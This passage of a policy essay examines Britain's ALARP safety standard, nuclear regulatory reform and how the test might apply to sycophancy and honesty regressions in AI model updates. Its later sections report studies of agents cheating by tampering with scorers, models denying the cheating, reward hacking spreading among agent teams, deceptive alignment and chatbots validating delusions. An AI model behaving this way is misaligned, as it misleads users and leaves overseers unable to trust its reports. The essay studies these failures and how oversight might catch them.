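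The list also has no weights. A company that can't tell whether a ratio of 4 is "gross" would instead have to decide whether it is "proportionate" by weighing six considerations, including how desirable its own project is. Recommendation 8 would probably reduce caution by making refusals easier to defend, but I doubt it would make the law easier to predict.

*The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (39 Essex Chambers, 2026) warns that the change could also affect every high-hazard industry that the 1974 Act governs. The duty would then change for oil platforms and chemical works, even though the review behind it examined only nuclear power.

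### The government's promise to define "grossly disproportionate"

In March 2026 the UK government accepted all 47 of Fingleton's recommendations in principle, but it intends to keep the word "grossly", which Fingleton wanted to remove. It promised instead to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation so that employers in the nuclear industry could tell what it means in practice. It said it would consult by the summer, make sure that any option maintained the protection of workers and the public, and aim to finalize the change by the end of the year.

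If the promise to maintain protection means that companies must still take every measure the law now requires, the definition can only discourage them from taking measures the law never required. That would be useful, because the filters and the ramp look like measures of this kind. But the definition would not excuse a company from a safeguard that costs three times its benefit.

It will need careful drafting. The government's summary reverses the comparison by saying that a duty-holder must act as long as the benefit is not grossly disproportionate to the cost. In the foreword, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, offered what he called a simple test, that a decision should not proceed if it adds cost and delay with "little meaningful benefit". A court would find that phrase no easier to apply than "gross".

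The government also plans to let ONR consider national security, climate and economic growth in its work. ONR would then weigh some of the wider benefits that Fingleton's sixth factor covers, which seems better than leaving that to the company that profits from the project.

### What has happened since March 2026

Most of the program is late.

| Commitment | Original date | Position in early December 2026 |
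|---|---|---|
| Expert panel's report on tolerable risk | June 2026 | Apparently still unpublished |
| Consultation on "grossly disproportionate" | Summer 2026 | No sign that it has opened |
| Final legal definition | End of 2026 | Very unlikely to be on time |
| Nuclear Regulation Bill | Announced in May 2026 | Apparently not yet introduced |
| ONR's revised safety principles | December 2026 | Consultation finished; final version expected this month |

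The expert panel was supposed to define "broadly acceptable", "tolerable" and "intolerable" for the nuclear sector. At the end of September, Wangmo reported an assessment that key clarifications, including the risk definitions, were more than 90 days overdue. A different body, the Nuclear Regulatory Implementation Panel, first met in the summer, but it does not define tolerable risk. Its job, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel*, is to check that the government, regulators and industry carry out the reforms.

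Ministers announced the Nuclear Regulation Bill in the King's Speech. The speech gave little detail, and the barristers at 39 Essex Chambers could only infer the bill's likely contents from Fingleton's recommendations. They thought it might need to amend the 1974 Act, or give ministers a new power, to give a redefined test a secure legal basis. In June a minister, Michael Shanks, told MPs that his department was actively working on the bill (Parallel Parliament, *Nuclear Power*, 2026). The Energy Independence Bill, which the government introduced on November 4, is separate legislation.

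Politics may account for some of the delay. World Nuclear News notes that Starmer and Rachel Reeves, the chancellor who had asked regulators and companies to review how they handle risk, have both left those posts. But Bradstock (2026) reported in November, in *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027*, that the government still planned to finish the overhaul by its original deadline, the end of 2027.

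ONR has moved faster than the ministers. It consulted on the safety principles from July 27 to September 18, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). Fyfe expected the wider review to cut ONR's guidance and documentation by 30% to 40%, and he thought this would leave people less room to pursue perfection.

Fingleton recommended that the government first define tolerable risk, as a judgment about how society values the benefits and dangers of nuclear power, and that regulators then rewrite their targets. ONR is instead about to settle new targets without that definition and may have to revise them again. The changes were meant to make the standard clearer, but for now they leave companies designing reactors less certain about it.

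### Whether a loose standard excuses too little

One company might overspend for fear of falling short of the standard, while another could use the standard as an excuse to do nothing. The duty-holder is the first to assess its own risk, and Fingleton found that the large majority of these assessments in the nuclear sector rely on qualitative arguments. He thinks this leads to disproportionate decisions and wants companies to use more cost-benefit analysis. But a company can also use a qualitative argument to avoid a worthwhile safeguard, and outsiders will find that argument harder to check than a calculation.

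Opponents of the reforms fear that the government is about to make such excuses easier. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue, in nuclear-news' *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), that the government bases its plans on assumption instead of evidence, downplays safety risks and denies any trade-offs. Bolt, general secretary of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, argues more broadly in *Regulations & Accidents* (2026) that the rules exist because nuclear power is inherently dangerous, citing the accidents at Windscale, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

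Stirling and Johnstone are right to be suspicious of a reform said to have no trade-offs. The government can save money without reducing protection only if the measures it drops provide almost none. The filters come close to meeting that condition, but a safeguard that costs three times its benefit still provides real protection. Fyfe, answering for ONR, told MPs that none of Fingleton's recommendations would require it to lower standards. That is reassuring about ONR's intentions, but it doesn't settle how a court would read a new statutory test.

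Bolt and the Sussex researchers object to weakening the rules, not to how loosely the current ones are worded, so none of this shows that vagueness itself has let companies do too little. The law also guards against that abuse by placing the burden of proof on the duty-holder, which should lose when the evidence is unclear, as the Coal Board did in Edwards.

The burden of proof protects people only if someone brings the case, though. A reactor developer has to satisfy an inspector before it can build, so doubt about the standard costs it money and makes it more cautious. A small factory may operate for years before an inspector visits. Until then, doubt costs the factory nothing, and its owner can resolve every close question in its favor. The same vague words can therefore lead to too much caution in one industry and too little in another, depending on whether the company needs permission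 first.

### The American proposal to keep only the limits

The United States is considering a more drastic response to vagueness. For about 50 years, its Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has required companies to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when doses are already below the legal limits. British regulators consider ALARA broadly equivalent to ALARP. In May 2025 President Trump criticized the principle in an order to overhaul nuclear regulation, and in July 2026 the NRC proposed to eliminate it. The existing limits would remain, according to the NPR report *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026).

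Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Brumfiel that ALARA was a fair idea but that in practice it forced companies into increasingly stringent measures. She also found it ambiguous, because people disagree about what is reasonable. British companies make the same complaints about ALARP. If Fingleton is right that other countries do not use gross disproportion, Caffrey's complaints arose in a system without it, which is a good reason to doubt that removing "gross" from British law would solve either problem.

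Dropping ALARA would certainly make compliance easier to predict, because a company would need to know only the dose and the limit. But the American limits are high enough that much of the protection has come from ALARA's open-ended duty. American regulators measure doses in rem (1 rem is 10 mSv). The last column below is calculated from the linear model's risk of 5% per sievert.

| American rule | Annual dose | Implied risk of death |
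|---|---|---|
| Limit for the public | 0.1 rem (1 mSv) | 1 in 20,000 |
| Limit for workers | 5 rem (50 mSv) | 1 in 400 |
| Proposed extension for some workers | 10 rem (100 mSv) | 1 in 200 |

The normal limit for workers is two and a half times the British one, and it implies a risk two and a half times R2P2's upper boundary for workers. The extension would let companies ask to expose some workers to 10 rem in a single year, as long as each worker's total stayed within 25 rem over five years.

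Suppose a technician receives 4 rem a year, and a $500 lead screen would reduce this to 2. ALARA clearly requires the screen, but the employer could leave it out if only the dose limits applied. A single national limit has to be achievable in the plants where reducing doses is hardest, so it requires very little of the plants where reducing them is easy.

The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the NRC's decision to keep the linear model, under which cutting a dose from 4 rem to 2 prevents as much harm as cutting it from 6 to 4. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists defended ALARA to Brumfiel, accepting that the principle might be imperfect but saying that it had reduced exposures to very low levels and that the NRC's own models suggest low doses do harm. Webb (2026), in *Radiation Protection*, goes further and argues that the evidence calls for tighter standards because the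 present ones underestimate the risk.

Someone who believed that low doses of radiation were harmless could consistently abolish ALARA. But a regulator that still assumes they are harmful needs to explain why a company should be free to ignore a cheap way of reducing them. The ambiguity of "reasonable" is a reason to write better guidance, and perhaps to set a level below which inspectors stop asking for further reductions, as ONR already does with its Basic Safety Objectives.

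### New technology and old rules

The best argument for an open standard is that it applies to machines nobody had thought of when Parliament passed the Act. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which Fingleton led, acknowledged in its interim report that people praise Britain's goal-based framework for its adaptability.

ONR found the European Pressurized Reactor broadly acceptable although its designers had worked to French standards, and it assessed the AP1000 largely from a document written for the American regulator. A detailed British rulebook might have forced both reactors to be redesigned. ONR has also run "sandboxes", in which companies propose novel ideas and regulators probe them without a formal application. In 2023 it and the Environment Agency used one to examine two possible uses of artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector. The duty to reduce risk already covered those uses,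 although no detailed rules for them existed.

People who are unsure how to apply an open standard, however, tend to use a number they already know. In Hitachi-GE's case, the law required only that the risk from its fuel pool be as low as reasonably practicable, but some inspectors applied a lift limit from a different kind of reactor. For such cases, Fingleton proposes that the duty-holder, not the regulator, should identify which practices are relevant, including those from aviation, pharmaceuticals and other high-hazard industries. This would make it harder for an inspector to impose an unsuitable rule, but it would also let a company choose the comparison that suits it, so the regulator would still need enough expertise to recognize a bad comparison.

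## Proposals to use ALARP for AI, and who would judge compliance

The earliest proposals to use ALARP for AI concerned machines that can physically injure people. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, applies the principle to self-driving cars because developers cannot find every situation in which a car will fail, and ALARP offers a rule for when to stop searching. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) follows British defence policy, under which duty-holders typically need evidence that a system's risk is tolerable and ALARP before they sign it off as acceptably safe.

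Later proposals extend the principle to fundamental rights and to catastrophes. None applies it to an update that makes a model more sycophantic or less honest, although one mentions sycophancy in passing.

### The standard in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required providers of high-risk AI systems to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible". High-risk systems are those that could endanger safety or fundamental rights, including those that affect access to jobs, education and essential services. In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argued that the requirement was unworkable because a provider can always take one more precaution.

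Their evidence comes from medical devices, which European law already regulated in the same words. An international standard had treated "as far as possible" as equivalent to ALARP, which let manufacturers consider cost. The Commission objected in 2010, and the standards body then clarified that manufacturers could not take economic considerations into account in Europe. The organizations that certify devices reported that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Some consultants told manufacturers to put their economic analysis in a separate document, so companies still weighed costs but certifiers could not see how.

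Certifiers came to accept "state of the art" measures as proof that a manufacturer had done everything possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino think "state of the art" means little more than current good practice in the industry. If so, a rule that seems absolute lets the industry decide how much risk the public bears.

They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness, and suggested ALARP as a possible "third way" if the negotiators could not agree. They liked that ALARP resolves doubts in favor of safety and can require more as the risk grows, which suits a technology with rare but very serious harms. They also said that risk managers understand it well. That claim is fair for HSE's version of ALARP, but the British courts have never settled whether the disproportion must be "gross".

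The negotiators did not adopt ALARP. The final text, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", whereas the Parliament had wanted "reasonably judged".

Read literally, this is stricter than British law, because "technically feasible" is much closer to Asquith's "physically possible" than to "reasonably practicable". Suppose a technically feasible €5 million redesign of a recruitment system would prevent €20,000 of harm. On a literal reading, the provider would have to carry it out, but under ALARP it could refuse because the cost is 250 times the benefit.

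Other parts of Article 9 soften this. The article covers only risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information, and it requires "appropriate and targeted" measures. A provider could argue that a €5 million redesign is neither. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which turns the Act into questions for providers, asks them to explain why eliminating a risk "is not reasonably feasible". The Act says "technically" rather than "reasonably", so at least some specialists already read a limit of reasonableness into it. Its questions also cover how providers define acceptable residual risk, which shows how much of the judgment the Act leaves to them.

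Nobody will test these readings soon, because the main group of high-risk systems now has until December 2, 2027 to comply, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The risk-management duties are unchanged. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Act takes full effect in 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and complains that this year's amendments mostly bought time.

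### When to stop testing a weld classifier

The most detailed calculation comes from an engineering paper, *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025), on when a company should let a machine-learning model inspect X-ray images of welds. Three of the five researchers list HSE as an affiliation, though the paper is not HSE policy.

They define model risk as the expected cost of using a model. For a weld in a given condition, it is:

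sum over all outputs of (probability of the output × cost of the decision it triggers)

The only risk from a model that nobody acts on is the cost of building it. The researchers compared three ways of inspecting welds. The first uses a human inspector, who costs £350 per image and, for the sake of the example, never makes a mistake. The second relies entirely on the classifier. The third, a hybrid, sends a weld to the inspector only if the classifier reports one of the two more serious defects, cracking or lack of penetration. Lack of penetration means that the weld metal does not go all the way through the joint.

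| True condition of the weld | Inspector | Classifier | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity (gas bubbles) | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

These are average costs per image, including repairs and later failures. The hybrid is cheapest for sound welds and the inspector is cheapest for defective ones, so the choice depends on how common defects are. If the three defects are equally common, the hybrid is cheapest overall when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound.

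The last row shows that an AI model can get a perfect test score and still carry enough risk to make a human inspector the better choice. In the trial, the classifier correctly identified all 60 welds that lacked penetration. But 60 successes cannot prove that it will never miss one, so the calculation still includes a chance of about 1 in 64 that it will call such a weld sound. An average failure costs about £97,500, so this chance adds roughly £1,500 to the expected cost of each of these welds.

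Di Francesco and colleagues then calculate what further testing would be worth. For 100 images of welds that lack penetration, perfect knowledge of the classifier's reliability would be worth £5,107, so no real test could be worth more. They consider the model's risk ALARP once further testing would cost more than it is worth.

This is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with a disproportion factor of 1. The paper's definition of ALARP uses "disproportionate" without "grossly". If the factor were 3 and the whole sum counted as a safety benefit, an operator could refuse further testing only if it cost more than about £15,300. The method would also work with a higher factor, but a company that adopted it as published would stop testing earlier than HSE's guidance allows.

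It is also easier to apply to a weld classifier than to a chatbot. The classifier has four possible outputs, and each leads to a decision with a known cost. A chatbot's developer usually doesn't know what a user did after reading a flattering answer.

### Risk thresholds and safety cases for frontier AI

Work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, has mostly treated ALARP as one option among several. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines how other industries decide what risk is acceptable. It describes two risk boundaries with ALARP applying between them, and notes that critics consider the principle vague and say it encourages harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation. It adds that a different rule could apply between the boundaries.

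Their own proposal is for companies to state in advance how much risk is too much. For example, a company might set a threshold that a model must not raise the likelihood of a certain amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a few percentage points. Because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, they propose using these risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which define what a model may be able to do before it needs more safeguards.

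A threshold set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the results, that whatever risk it found is acceptable. ALARP protects less against this because the answer depends on what each possible measure costs, and the company supplies that figure. But a fixed threshold also gives a company an incentive to produce a low estimate of the risk, as Koessler and colleagues acknowledge. Their work covers risks to public safety and security, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI.

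The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that companies have since begun to write down criteria for accepting risk, but that no established mechanism exists for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. For autonomous robots, *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the remaining risk should be limited, justified and open to reassessment. These conditions are close to HSE's for a tolerable risk.

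*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) brings ALARP into safety cases. A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British nuclear regulation introduced the method in 1965, and several AI developers now refer to it in their safety policies.

The three York researchers think AI developers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the method. Developers tend to argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong with it. In aviation, the argument rests on engineering decisions made throughout development, and crash-free test flights are only one part of it. A proper safety case also continues until the system is retired, so developers would have to revisit the argument when they update a model. This matters for a model that changes every few months.

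Their own example covers deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's goals while pursuing others, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They turn to ALARP because, if extinction counts as infinitely bad, even a negligible chance of it makes the risk infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem by letting a company release the model once the burden of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

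That doesn't follow if the harm really is infinite, because no finite cost can be disproportionate to an infinite benefit. The company would have to take every possible measure, including never releasing the model. ALARP helps only after someone has put a finite value on the catastrophe, and then the result depends almost entirely on the catastrophe's probability. At the 2024 figure of £2,467,000 per death, 8 billion deaths come to about £20 quadrillion. With a disproportion factor of 10, a company would have to spend up to about £200 million to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of that outcome, or £200 billion to remove a one-in-a-million chance, and nobody can currently tell those two probabilities apart.

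Feakins and colleagues also list sycophancy, which could amplify bias or cause psychological harm, among the harms that definitions of catastrophe leave out. Later they describe a developer that trains a model on human preferences to stop it from helping with weapons. The "risk owner", their term for a duty-holder, may then accept more sycophancy as a side effect. They don't say how the risk owner should decide whether the increase is small enough, or whether the risk owner would have to apply a cheap remedy before accepting it.

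### The objection that ALARP is too strict and too lax

In the appendix to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, write that ALARP might be too rigorous for an immature technology, too lax, or both. ALARP can be stricter than the car industry's usual standard, "absence of unreasonable risk", because a manufacturer that has met that standard must still take any further practicable measure. But with a new technology, there may be no practicable way to reduce risk to a level the public would accept, so a company could comply with ALARP and still sell a dangerous product.

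The second half of the objection is more serious. In Britain, the upper limit on risk comes from HSE's intolerable region, not from the test of gross disproportion. No regulator has set an equivalent limit for AI, so a developer that adopted only the test would have no upper limit on risk.

The objection that ALARP is too strict is weaker, because a company can always refuse a measure whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would reduce. But researchers in a young field keep finding cheap new safeguards, and each one could force a developer to revisit a decision it thought was settled.

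Koopman and Widen also distrust any standard based only on total harm. They imagine self-driving cars that halve road deaths overall but double pedestrian deaths, a trade-off many people would reject. ALARP handles this case fairly well, since a duty-holder in Britain cannot excuse one risk by reducing another. A manufacturer that could protect the pedestrians at a reasonable cost would have to do so, regardless of the lives saved elsewhere.

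### Who would judge a model update

In Britain, "reasonably practicable" gets its meaning from inspectors who apply it to particular workplaces, courts that decide disputed cases, and decades of good practice that most employers can follow without a calculation. A developer about to release a chat model has no such inspectors, courts or established practice for sycophancy.

Several institutions might judge compliance. The developer has its own release committee and publishes system cards. In Europe, Article 9 of the AI Act will apply to high-risk uses, and the Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. In the United States, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported this month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline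 for external auditor*.

| Institution | What it judges against | Whether it covers behavioral regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Internal release committee | The company's own policy | If the company chooses |
| System card | No fixed threshold | Partly, through published scores |
| Article 9 of the AI Act | Technical feasibility and acceptable remaining risk | Only in high-risk uses, such as recruitment |
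| EU code of practice | Criteria that the company sets for itself | Only if they contribute to a large-scale "systemic" risk |
| Outside auditors in the US | Minimum standards due by January 31, 2027 | Not specified so far |

A release committee knows the most about an update and can act before anyone is harmed, but it belongs to the company that loses money from any delay. OpenAI has pledged to treat honesty and personality as launch-blocking concerns, but the pledge lets its own staff decide when a regression is bad enough to block a launch.

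Bank regulation suggests a way to make such a committee more independent. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators in Britain and the United States wrote rules for the mathematical models that banks rely on. As Di Francesco and colleagues explain, a British bank must keep an inventory of its models and have a separate team challenge the people who build them, and its board is accountable for the results. A regulator enforces these requirements. Without a regulator, a committee can easily produce what safety engineers call "paper safety", documents that approve a decision the company has already made.

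System cards can give outsiders some evidence of behavioral regressions. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.1, for example, disclosed small declines on tests of emotional reliance and mental health. But cards typically report only the risk, not the sacrifice needed to reduce it, and ALARP compares the two. To judge whether OpenAI should have fixed those declines before release, a reader would need to know which remedies it had considered and how much money, delay or lost capability each would have required. A short list of rejected measures, with reasons, would make a card much more like the case a British duty-holder has to present.

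The European instruments cover sycophancy only in limited cases. If an update made a recruitment assistant more likely to endorse a manager's first impression of a candidate, it could produce unfair rejections, so it would fall under Article 9 once the duty applies. The same change in a general chatbot normally would not. The code of practice applies to the largest general-purpose models, but it concentrates on four systemic risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Only harmful manipulation resembles sycophancy, and the code describes it as strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behavior. A developer whose model had become too flattering by accident could plausibly argue that this description did not apply.

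Outside auditors look more promising because they could examine the costs that a system card leaves out. Di Francesco and colleagues propose a procedure in which an auditor would trace which decisions depend on the model, check how the company looked for and measured failures, and ask for evidence that the cost of reducing risk further would be disproportionate. The company would have to revisit its case whenever it retrained the model.

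The American agreement doesn't yet provide for this. Companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due, so the first auditors will start work without those standards. The commitments are also voluntary, which fits the American preference for guidance over binding duties that *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* describes. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own procedure, but if that procedure permits any regression that users seem to like, a clean audit will be little evidence that the update was acceptable. The January standards could fix this by requiring companies to test for behavioral regressions and justify the ones they leave in place.

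Good practice is the hardest part to replace. HSE vets a practice before recognizing it, but AI companies mostly follow one another. Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that in early 2023 Google announced it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to accept, in order to keep up with OpenAI. British nuclear companies complain that copying one another raises standards. Among AI developers in a race, the same habit could lower standards, and a test that used industry practice as its baseline would then become weaker too.

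Fraser and Bello y Villarino therefore want regulators and affected groups to help decide what is acceptable, and they doubt that technical standards bodies, which industry insiders dominate, have the legitimacy to decide alone. Koessler and colleagues also consider regulators the most legitimate choice. A regulator could start by recognizing one modest practice, such as comparing a model's sycophancy with the previous version's before every release, and putting the burden of proof on any developer that skipped it, as British law does with employers. It would not first have to settle the disproportion factor or the value of an honest answer.

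## The test applied to a sycophancy or honesty regression

A developer that compares an update's sycophancy with the previous version's has taken the first step of Asquith's computation, which applies here by analogy with British workplaces. It would next estimate the added risk and who bears it, list the measures that could reduce it, and work out what each would cost. For every measure it rejected, it would have to prove that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

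### The baseline and the added risk

The natural baseline is the version that users have now, including its system prompt and memory, because HSE tells duty-holders reviewing an existing plant to start from the current situation. The developer should run this version and the update on the same conversations. *PARROT* (Çelebi, El Hussieni and Ezerceli, 2025) tests a model on two forms of the same question, one neutral and one in which an authority asserts a false answer, and measures how far accuracy falls. Comparing that fall across the two versions distinguishes an update that gives in more easily from one that has become worse at the subject.

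The developer also needs an older baseline, because six updates that each add half a case of harmful validation per 10,000 conversations would raise the rate from 2 to 5 without any single one looking alarming. ALARP covers the whole risk, including the old version's rate, so a developer that could easily bring the rate down from 2 to 1 would have to do so even if there had been no regression.

For the added risk, a developer could adapt the model-risk formula of Di Francesco and colleagues:

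added risk = sum over all situations and answers of (frequency of the situation × change in the probability of the answer × harm the answer causes)

A single sycophancy score can't replace this sum. An update that makes the model praise bad poems more often, but also challenge paranoid beliefs more often, could worsen the average score while making users safer.

The most important failures may also be too rare for an ordinary test to detect. Suppose harmful validation occurs in 2 of every 10,000 high-stakes conversations with the old version and 5 with the new one. If the developer tests each version on 1,000 such conversations, there is about an even chance that it finds no cases in either. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 61,000 conversations per version. A developer can simulate that many, but the result is reliable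 only to the extent that the simulated users behave like real ones. It can also write harder conversations that provoke more failures, but the test then no longer measures how often failures occur in actual use.

### How often current models flatter and cheat

Published sycophancy rates vary widely, partly because the tests measure different things. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 11,587 prompts from three datasets. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. When users described harmful conduct, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto their own work, the models endorsed it in 47% of the replies that took a side.

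Those models, which included GPT-4o, are now old. In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. It gives Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released in November, a sycophancy score of 17.0%. The tests differ, so this doesn't mean sycophancy has fallen by two thirds. *Syco-bench*, for example, has four parts, which measure whether a model sides with the user against a friend, mirrors the user's position, prefers an idea because the user had it, and plays along with delusions. A developer can choose to report only the part that improved.

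Longer conversations expose other weaknesses. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 frontier models on 904 scenarios in six categories, including honesty. Many of the scenarios escalate over several turns, and even the best models had gaps in particular categories. Spiral-Bench, a test by the researcher Sam Paech, simulates 30 conversations with an impressionable user. According to The Decoder, GPT-5 and o3 scored more than 86 for safety, while one version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4.

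For agents, which carry out tasks, the closest measure of dishonesty is cheating. Gray Swan gives agents ordinary tasks and counts the share of runs in which they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds figures for Claude and Grok.

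| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The range is wide enough to show that a low rate is achievable, which would matter to a regulator looking for good practice. But with so few repeats, a gap as small as the one between 0.8% and 1.1% could easily be chance and should not be called a regression.

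If an agent takes a shortcut and admits it, the agent has broken a rule but hasn't deceived anyone. Hiding the shortcut is dishonest, and it is common. The UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of them would not admit to cheating when asked. A developer should therefore measure how often a model admits to cheating as well as how often it cheats, since an update could make admissions rarer without changing the rate of cheating.

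All of these rates come from tests, and models can behave worse in use. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) used two weeks of real context from 38 people and found that a memory profile of the user increased overly affirmative answers by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The effect varied by model and type of context. The problem is bigger when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and found that among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A developer that tests agents one at a time could therefore report a very low rate for a model that often cheats in a team.

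### What sycophantic answers do to people's judgment

The best evidence that sycophancy affects users comes from three preregistered experiments by Cheng and colleagues, with 2,405 participants. Each compared two groups, one given a sycophantic reply about a personal conflict and the other a non-sycophantic reply.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
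|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict from their own lives, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The live chat is the most realistic of the three and has the smallest effects. They are still substantial for a single eight-turn conversation, and the researchers had matched the sycophantic model's endorsement rate to that of leading commercial systems.

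These numbers can't be used directly in an ALARP computation, though. In the two imagined conflicts, the non-sycophantic reply agreed with the crowd that the participant was wrong, so criticism rather than flattery may explain some of the difference. An update also usually makes a somewhat sycophantic model more sycophantic, rather than turning a frank model into a sycophantic one, and nobody has measured the effect of that smaller change. Finally, participants reported only what they intended to do, and the experiment didn't check whether they later apologized.

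In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a neutral AI for comparison and followed people for longer. In their main study, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters with an assigned AI every other day for three weeks or had no AI. Those with the sycophantic AI ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), a small difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. They did not spend less time with other people.

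In a separate experiment with 1,099 participants, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other party more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with a neutral AI. Cheng and colleagues asked about different things, so the results are compatible, but this one makes the criticism explanation more plausible. A cautious developer would treat an effect on judgment as established but its size as uncertain.

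Both groups also found that people like sycophancy. Of 500 participants who tried three unlabeled AIs, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an earlier version of the Cheng experiments, participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality. An A/B test based on ratings will therefore tend to favor the regression. In ALARP terms, a good A/B result shows what the developer might sacrifice by holding the update back, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

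### Where the link to harm is missing

The risk from a given sycophancy rate depends on how often the model gives real users bad answers, and how often those users believe the answers, act on them and are harmed as a result. The experiments provide good evidence on whether users believe bad answers, but very little on whether they act on them. The evidence on harm consists almost entirely of reported cases.

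Some of those cases are grave. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The paper cites almost 300 documented cases of this kind. Its main contribution is a simulation in which even an ideal reasoner, who updates every belief exactly as probability theory requires, can spiral into delusion when a chatbot is biased toward agreement. This makes it credible that sycophancy causes such delusions and weakens the excuse that only irrational users are at risk, but a developer can't learn from a simulation how often this happens.

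*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzes 185 reports from users and people who knew them. Delusions featured in 55.1% of the reports. The chatbot validated the person's beliefs in 59 reports (31.9%) and challenged them in only 1.6%. This is what one would expect if sycophancy contributed to the harm, but people who had the same conversations and came to no harm had no reason to file a report. Without knowing how many such people there are, one can't estimate the probability of harm from these reports.

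A larger collection has the same gap. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, 328 of which involve sycophancy. An AI classifier labels the reports, rating 40.7% of all the incidents as negligible and 3.4% as severe. The 3.4% can't be used as the probability that a regression does severe harm, because people post about incidents that upset them, the reports are unverified, and the severity ratings cover every type of misbehavior, including deleted files.

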